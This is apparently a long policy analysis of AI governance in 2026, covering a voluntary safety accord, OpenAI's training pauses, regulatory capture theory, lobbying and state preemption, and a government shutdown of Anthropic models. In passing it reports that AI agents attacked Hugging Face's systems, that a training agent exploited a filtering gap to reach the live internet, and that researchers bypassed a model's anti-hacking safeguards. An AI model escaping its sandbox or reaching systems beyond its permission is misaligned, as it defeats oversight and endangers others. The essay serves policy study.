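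On September 29, President Trump backed self-regulation by signing an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies agreed to put "robust internal controls" in place, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee at each company to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord also covers protection against AI systems reaching other systems unintentionally. Trump said "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies were already taking some of these measures or had already promised them.

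The accord includes an external auditor, which is a step towards third-party oversight, but the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor what the companies did.

The accord's timing is stronger evidence for this prediction than its contents are. It followed a summer in which AI agents repeatedly got out of their makers' control and even the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. That moment favoured binding federal rules as much as any, yet the president asked the companies to police themselves.

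### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI also stopped some of its work twice in 2026, although no law required it to. In July, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then suspended much of the use of its frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused parts of its development over safety concerns before, and its framework had committed it to a pause once a model reached the Critical level.

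The September pause began with a smaller incident. On September 20 an agent in training was doing a search task on a stored copy of the web and was not supposed to reach the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a human team received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, while ChatGPT and its other public services continued. The pause ended on October 1, and frontier training now runs without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

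The two pauses are the best evidence that a company will restrain itself even when doing so hurts it. They also show the limits of a company's knowledge. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI explaining that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Nobody outside the company could question that assumption beforehand, and OpenAI discovered that it was wrong when the agent reached it. Nobody outside the company had to agree before training resumed, either. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence in its additional safeguards.

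During the pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases, as used in aviation or nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI would be hard.

Employees may be best placed to notice when such an argument is weak. On November 24 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Their doubts give both companies a reason to hold models back, but Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

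### Why each company may cut testing

According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. Competition can therefore lead to less testing than any of the competitors want.

Suppose two companies share a market, and each earns 5 if both test fully and release at the same time. If one cuts its testing, it releases first and takes 4 from its rival. It also makes an accident more likely, and this added risk costs each company 2 on average, because customers and politicians would turn against both. If both cut their testing, neither gains a lead, and the added risks cost each company 4.

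| | Company B tests fully | Company B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| Company A tests fully | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
| Company A cuts testing | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather both test fully, which gives them 5 each, than both cut testing, which gives them 1 each. But if B tests fully, A gets 7 by cutting and 5 by testing. If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and −1 by testing. A does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both cut and end up with 1. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

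The result depends on the gain from being first (4) being larger than the share of the risk that falls on the company that cuts testing (2). Defenders of self-regulation are in effect claiming that the company's own risk is larger than the gain. If lawsuits and lost customers raised the company's own cost from 2 to 5, cutting testing when the rival didn't would bring in 4 instead of 7, and full testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Harm to the rival doesn't affect the decision, and neither would any harm to the public that the company doesn't have to pay for.

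The two companies may also keep testing fully if they expect to compete again with every new generation of models. A company that cuts testing now gains 2 once and then loses 4 in each later round, assuming that its rival stops testing fully in response. Testing fully is therefore the better choice as long as each company values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But this works only if each can see whether the other is cutting, and neither believes that the next model will settle the race for good. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models an AI race in which the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. It therefore seems safer for rivals to share evidence of their precautions than of their progress.

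OpenAI's leaders have been trying to make the race more like the repeated version. In August Sam Altman, the chief executive, told staff that the company might slow down and that he hoped rivals would follow, though Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) notes that an agreement among competitors could face antitrust challenges. In September Altman hinted at a coordinated plan in an interview with Oreskovic (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). On November 30 the company proposed shared standards that would require every developer to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing agreed levels of capability, but it did not set those levels. OpenAI has paused alone twice, which suggests that its real payoffs are milder than those in the table. But it doesn't seem to expect to keep pausing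 alone indefinitely, since it keeps asking its rivals to join.

### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear power companies faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by the end of the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

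The institute sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to each plant about every two years. They watch people work for about two weeks, then write a confidential report and grade the plant. The institute began announcing the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, which embarrassed those with badly run plants in front of their peers. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so operators have a financial reason to improve. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. The public regulator was also tightening its demands in those years, so the institute was not responsible for the whole decline.

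In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that companies put up with the institute's intrusive inspections because, after Three Mile Island, each operator believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant in the country. Federal law also required all reactor operators to help pay if an accident at one plant caused damage beyond that plant's insurance. The companies had little to lose by helping one another, since most were regional monopolies and did not compete for customers.

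The institute still needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The institute's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. While the plant was closed, the institute sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left in 1988. In Rees's account, peer pressure worked on most companies most of the time, but the worst performer changed only when an agency that could close the plant backed the institute's criticism.

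The chemical industry shows what can happen without that backing. American chemical companies set up the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections or real penalties. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members and found that the members improved more slowly. Some companies apparently gained the reputation that came with membership without making the effort to reduce their pollution.

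As with nuclear power, the public may well blame the whole AI industry for one company's disaster. There are also few enough frontier developers to meet as a group, as they did in September. But they compete for the same customers, and how they train and test their models is commercially valuable in a way that a power station's maintenance routine is not. The accord also does not bind developers in China, whereas the nuclear institute included every operator whose accident could have shut down the American industry.

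The larger difference is that a nuclear operator knew good grades made a shutdown less likely, while an AI company has much less reason to think that careful testing will keep the government away. Washington has shown that it can get a model withdrawn, so AI companies do have something to fear. But the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and the accord neither protects a company that follows it from similar treatment nor threatens a company that ignores it. AI companies therefore have less reason to submit to inspection by their rivals. An agency with the power to halt unsafe training would give them more reason to do so. Companies might then police one another quite effectively, though they would no longer be the only ones who could stop a model.

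## The case that industry will shape the rules

If a government can stop a model, the companies that build models have a strong reason to influence how it uses that power. On this prediction, governments will adopt binding rules, but mostly on terms the largest companies can accept. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have described several ways this could happen, most of which would work even on a government that understood AI well.

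### How an industry can steer its regulator

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $400 million a year each and would be worth $6.6 billion a year to the American public. The public would gain more than three times what the companies would lose, but only about $20 per person. A company that lowers the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points saves $40 million a year on average, enough to pay for a large lobbying office. A $20 gain hardly justifies spending an evening writing to Congress, especially since a citizen who doesn't write still gets the $20 if other people's letters get the rule passed.

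George Stigler made a similar argument about regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Politicians need votes and money. An industry can supply both, and in return it asks for things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors. Stigler concluded that industries usually obtain their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. The board knew a lot about airlines, but the theory assumes that voters know little because they have no good reason to follow the subject.

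Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, explain why a company would pay to keep its information advantage. In their model, a firm knows something that the legislature does not, and an agency sometimes finds it out. The agency can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose a dangerous AI model needs safeguards costing $200 million and a harmless one needs only $50 million. The agency tests a model and learns that it is dangerous. If the agency tells Congress, the company has to spend $200 million. If the agency reports that it found nothing, Congress treats the model as harmless and the company spends $50 million. The company would therefore pay up to $150 million for the agency's silence, perhaps through well-paid jobs for officials who leave the agency.

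Congress can reward the agency for what it finds, or it can reduce what a company gains from the agency's silence. If Congress required $120 million in safeguards whenever the agency reported nothing, the company would gain only $80 million from silence, but the maker of each harmless model would waste $70 million. Laffont and Tirole show that a legislature worried about capture should reduce this gain and accept some waste. In their model, companies also have more influence over the agency than safety campaigners do, because an agency that can only hide evidence has nothing to offer a group that wants it published.

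In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm earns more when the legislature knows less. In Crawford and Sobel's, a company can gain from being able to prove the facts, because it dislikes a rule that is too lax as well as one that is too strict. Which model fits AI better probably depends on the AI system, since a company whose system is harmless wants officials to know that, while a company whose system is dangerous may not want them to know.

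The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes a slower way for companies to shape rules in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). Before a US agency issues a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency overlooked an important objection, but nobody is penalized for submitting too much, so companies have good reason to send hundreds of pages of technical objections. The agency's staff spend their time answering them and may soften the rule to avoid a lawsuit. Groups with only a few employees can't keep up and drop out. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011), a study of US rules on toxic air pollution, found that public interest groups had commented on only about half of them.

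The agency Wagner describes may have expertise, but it is short of time. No US federal agency yet writes detailed binding rules for frontier models, so companies have little opportunity to overwhelm one with information. That would change if Congress told an agency to write such rules.

James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) argues that regulators lean towards people they identify with, people whose status they admire and people they know socially, even without payments or piles of documents from industry. Before the crisis of 2008, officials who saw themselves as part of a sophisticated financial world were more willing to believe that new financial products were safe. This influence is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is with AI. Hiring experts may increase it, because the people who know most about frontier models have often worked for the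 companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, recruited Geoffrey Irving, who became its chief scientist, from Google DeepMind. Kwak's idea is hard to test, because an official who has absorbed the industry's outlook looks much like one who has been persuaded by a good argument.

| Theory | How the industry gets its way | Who has to lack knowledge or time |
|---|---|---|
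| Olson and Stigler | Organisation, votes and money | Voters |
| Laffont and Tirole | Favours to an agency that keeps quiet | The legislature, but not the agency |
| Wagner | More technical material than staff can process | The agency, mainly short of time |
| Kwak | Shared identity, status and friendships | Nobody, though unclear evidence helps |
| McCarty | The agency can learn only from the firm | The agency |

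Only McCarty's theory, in which outcomes move closer to what the firm wants as policy becomes more complex, really depends on the regulator not understanding the industry. A government that hired several hundred AI engineers would block that route and narrow Wagner's, but it would not reduce the influence of campaign money. It would also give companies a new reason to court the agency, because an agency that can test models may produce findings that companies want withheld. Withholding them would be easier while the White House's testing framework is unpublished, since outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the testers had held anything back.

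### What experts and news reports show

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Agenda-setting, or steering which issues policymakers take up, came up in 15 interviews, more than any other channel of influence. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture (influence over researchers) in ten, and information management (control over what officials learn) in nine. Media capture and cultural capture through status, the latter part of Kwak's theory, each came up in seven.

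The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. The outcome was somewhat different for Stigler's airlines, where strict rules kept newcomers out.

These counts measure how many experts mentioned each channel, not how much influence companies gain through it, and 17 people who study AI policy may share the same worries because they read the same things. The ranking is still informative about the role of officials' ignorance. Information management, the channel that depends most directly on officials knowing less than companies, came up in only about half of the interviews, well behind agenda-setting and advocacy.

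Abeba Birhane and colleagues (2026) identified 27 mechanisms of industry influence in 100 news articles. News articles can establish that companies have tried a tactic, and they can reveal tactics that an interviewer would not think to ask about. They can't show how common each tactic is, because journalists report what is new, visible or scandalous. Newspapers may never report a quiet meeting that changes a clause in a bill, or the many meetings that change nothing. News articles also rarely show what the government would have done without the companies' influence.

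One example is the accord that President Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) quotes a source who says that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about what became the pact at a state dinner the week before. If the source is right, the head of a regulated company helped set the agenda for the government's response to a summer of AI accidents, and that response was to let companies police themselves. But the account rests on one unnamed person, and Trump, who had previously shown little interest in binding rules, might well have chosen something similar without Zuckerberg.

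### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

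Much of the growth in lobbying spending comes from companies that are new to Washington. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million, according to Financial Times figures cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the second quarter Anthropic alone was spending more than Nvidia. Federal disclosures cover everything a company lobbies about, including data centres, chip exports and government contracts, so only some of this money concerns safety rules. They also leave out lobbying in the states, which have produced most of the binding American rules.

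These sums are small compared with what is at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), while they and Nvidia together are spending on lobbying at a rate of about $30 million a year. The economist Gordon Tullock pointed out a similar gap in American politics in the 1970s. The gap could mean that influence is cheap or that money buys less of it than people assume. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder favoured the second explanation in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), after finding little evidence that campaign contributions change how legislators vote.

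AI companies and their backers tried to shape the rules by spending on the 2026 midterm elections. Before the vote, AI developers and a few wealthy executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and other political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on political money. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

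The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not go towards elections, as Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

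Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

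It did worse in November. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. Cryptocurrency groups supplied about two thirds of that money, so the losses partly reflect another industry's spending. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

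Losing close races does not prove that Leading the Future wasted its money, because it put most of its general election spending into safe seats, where its candidates were going to win anyway. If the aim is access to those legislators, the number of close races won is the wrong measure. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) says cryptocurrency groups also spend on safe seats, to reward loyal legislators and improve their win rates. White also argues that the defeats have reduced legislators' fear of the cryptocurrency groups, which gave those groups much of their leverage; AI groups had less of a reputation to lose.

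Olson's theory fits the election results only in part. The same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. People who live near a data centre bear its noise, water use and effect on electricity bills, so each of them has a lot at stake and they organise. The risks of an unsafe model are spread thinly across everyone, so Olson would expect companies to win on that issue.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

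The industry's clearest request has been for a single federal law to replace the various state ones. A developer usually releases the same model throughout the country, so in practice the model has to satisfy the strictest state, or several states whose definitions conflict. This burden may fall hardest on small developers, who have fewer lawyers. But Congress has passed no general AI safety law, so overriding state laws without adding federal rules would leave companies with almost no specific duties.

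In 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that neither the president nor the agency has the power to cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's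 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Colorado and Utah did change course. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia went on to unseat a state senator despite having stood up to the White House on AI. In Connecticut, by contrast, technology companies lost their fight over state rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade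 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The terms on offer in Congress have become less favorable to the companies. On June 4 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

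In July its sponsors took out the part about frontier developers and introduced it separately as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, and regulate businesses that use AI.

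On November 19, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan called for a federal "floor". If federal law required an audit every year and a state required one every six months, the bill as introduced could block the state's rule, but a floor would let it stand. Someone would still have to decide which rule is more protective when, for example, a state requires faster reports about fewer kinds of incident. The leading bill is being revised to protect stronger state rules, and the new House takes over in January. Any bill will also need the signature of a president who wanted a light standard.

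| Who | What they wanted | What they had by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House | A light national standard in place of state laws | No statute, and no court ruling against a state |
| Leading the Future | One national set of light rules | No national rules, and a less friendly House |
| xAI | To overturn Colorado's 2024 law | A milder Colorado law |
| EPIC | States free to regulate AI | No federal override, but a weaker law in Colorado |
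| Trahan | Federal audits and reporting, and lately a floor for state laws | A bill under revision |

The industry and its allies in government have been much better at softening or stopping rules than at passing the law they want. American institutions favour a bill's opponents, because it has to get through both chambers and past the president, and they can stop it at any of these steps. Outsiders can't easily tell this kind of influence from self-regulation, because when it succeeds there is no rule to examine. But blocking federal law also leaves state laws in place, so companies that might otherwise prefer no law at all keep asking Congress to pass one.

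### Weak rules, or strict rules that keep newcomers out

Companies can benefit from lenient rules, or from demanding rules that hurt their competitors more. The established airlines benefited in the second way from the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules. If complying with a rule costs $10 million a year whatever the company's size, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $15 million spends two thirds. The large company may then sincerely support the rule and also profit from it.

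Some people suspect AI companies of seeking regulation that would protect them from competitors. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the United States should license the most capable models, which critics saw as an attempt to lock in the company's lead. By 2025 he had changed direction, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

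The American proposals of 2026 don't look much like barriers to entry. The FRONTIER Act's requirements scale with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and one of the bill's sponsors describes it as aimed at a handful of companies. The federal testing framework exempts developers who publish their weights. The cost of building a leading system already keeps most newcomers out, and a $5 million audit would add only 1 percent to a $500 million project. A licence would be a more serious obstacle, because an official could refuse it or take a year to decide, and a start-up might run out of money while it waited.

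There is more evidence for weak rules. The FRONTIER Act would require model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The leading companies already publish the first two and promised outside audits in the September accord, so the Act would require little more of them. It would still force less careful companies to catch up and make it harder for the leaders to drop a practice when it became inconvenient.

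### What would count as proof

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture far too easily. They argue that an accuser should first say what the public interest required, in a form that others could dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser should also show that the industry intended the change and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it. They do not think it is enough to show that an industry lobbied and then liked the result. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where regulation still helps people but less than it should.

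Colorado is probably the best American candidate for capture so far, but it only partly meets the test. xAI showed clear intent by going to court, and the law moved in the direction its opponents wanted. But Governor Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, and a legislature may reasonably decide that a law is too vague or too burdensome for small businesses. Showing capture would require arguing that the testing requirements were worth their cost and that Colorado would have kept them without industry pressure. The Justice Department's suit complicates this further, since the federal government had its own reasons to oppose the law.

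The override campaign as a whole is a weaker case, since companies have mostly not got what they asked for. A version of the FRONTIER Act that only wrote existing company practices into law might count as weak capture, if there were evidence that Congress had been ready to demand more and that lobbying had stopped it. The test is even harder to apply to the fears that Wei and colleagues recorded, because when no law passes, there is no text to compare with an earlier draft, and a divided Congress often fails to pass laws even when industry doesn't oppose them.

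Companies also disagree with one another, which is a problem for any theory that gives "the industry" a single preference. In the Bores primary, the network that wants stronger safeguards spent nearly twice as much as its opponent, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's backing for that network also partly avoids Olson's problem, because a well-funded company is paying for a position that millions of citizens may share but would not organise to defend.

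Whether this rivalry protects the public depends on what the companies disagree about. Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a government learns most from competing advisers when their biases point in opposite directions. If Anthropic wants stricter rules than the public interest requires, perhaps because they would burden its competitors more, its quarrel with Leading the Future should reveal useful facts. If Anthropic merely wants slightly less lax rules than OpenAI's backers do, legislators may mistake its position for the strict end of the debate when it is somewhere in the middle. The rivalry helps very little where the companies agree, and companies on both sides of the election fight signed the September accord on self-policing.

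## The case that governments will wait and then intervene abruptly

If companies block a rule, the danger it was meant to address remains, and it may grow while few people in government are watching. If the prediction of abrupt intervention is right, an incident will then lead the government to react within days, using whatever legal powers it already has.

### Why attention comes in bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a legislature or a president can deal with only a few issues at a time and leaves the rest to small groups of officials, specialists and companies. The members of these groups mostly agree with one another and make minor adjustments. American nuclear power worked this way in the 1950s and 1960s, when the federal agency that regulated reactors also promoted them. Then courts, states and other congressional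 committees began to listen to critics, and by the end of the 1970s utilities had stopped ordering reactors. Much of this change came before Three Mile Island, so people can credit a famous accident with a shift that was already under way. In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner found a similar pattern in federal spending, where most yearly changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and medium-sized ones are rarer than in a bell curve.

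Waiting does harm even if the government catches up in the end. Suppose the right strictness of an AI rule, on the earlier model's 0-to-1 scale, rises by 0.1 a year as models become more dangerous, and each year's loss is the square of the gap between the right strictness and the actual one. A government that catches up at the end of every year has a gap of 0.1 each year, so its losses total 0.05 over five years. A government that waits until the gap reaches 0.5 loses 0.55 (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25), eleven times as much. It then has to tighten the rule by 0.5 all at once, without having seen how smaller changes worked.

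An incident often ends the wait. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland calls an event a "focusing event" if it is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests worse to come, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at nearly the same time. Because everyone finds out together, specialists lose their usual chance to handle the matter quietly. Birkland compared how Congress responded to different kinds of disaster and found that much depended on who was ready to use them. After earthquakes, seismologists and engineers came to hearings with proposals for safer buildings. No comparable group did this after hurricanes, and those hearings were mostly about relief money.

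AI problems can build up unnoticed, as they did when Anthropic's models got into two companies' systems undetected. When a problem reaches American officials, they have few options between a polite request and a ban. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses emergency export controls and private pressure because it has no trusted way to evaluate a model's risks and no proportionate remedies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private orders to use.

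### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic treated its Mythos models as dangerous from the start because they are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the first version to 12 American companies so they could repair their own systems, and later to about 40 more. According to a Washington Post account relayed by Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, officials then approved a list of 111 further organisations, after which Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. These included a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

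The White House was publicly heading the other way. Its June 2 executive order on voluntary testing explicitly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Lobbying had reportedly cut the testing period from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. The US government had helped test those safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release (Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported that they had bypassed the safeguards. Officials apparently learned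 this from Amazon rather than from their own tests, so they lacked information about a model they had already had access to.

Accounts differ on how deliberately Amazon raised the alarm. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes calls to senior officials from Amazon and at least five other companies that evening and the next morning.

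An Anthropic source in the same Axios story said that at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. An official said that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

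This step shows the lack of legal authority most clearly. No federal statute let a department halt a release over weak safeguards, so Lutnick used a law about foreigners. He intended the worldwide shutdown. When chief executive Dario Amodei called to say the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted by Axios.

Lutnick's letter justified the export controls by citing a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but gave no technical evidence. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass gave users something like a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and other sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would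 be the first test of the new executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It doubted that any developer could yet make a model that resists every bypass attempt, so in its view the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic still accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

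More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained. If they are right, officials lacked the expertise to see that Amazon had found something routine. If Sacks is right, the government's testers had missed a serious weakness before the launch. A US official says the government ran its own tests after Amazon's warning, but it has not published them.

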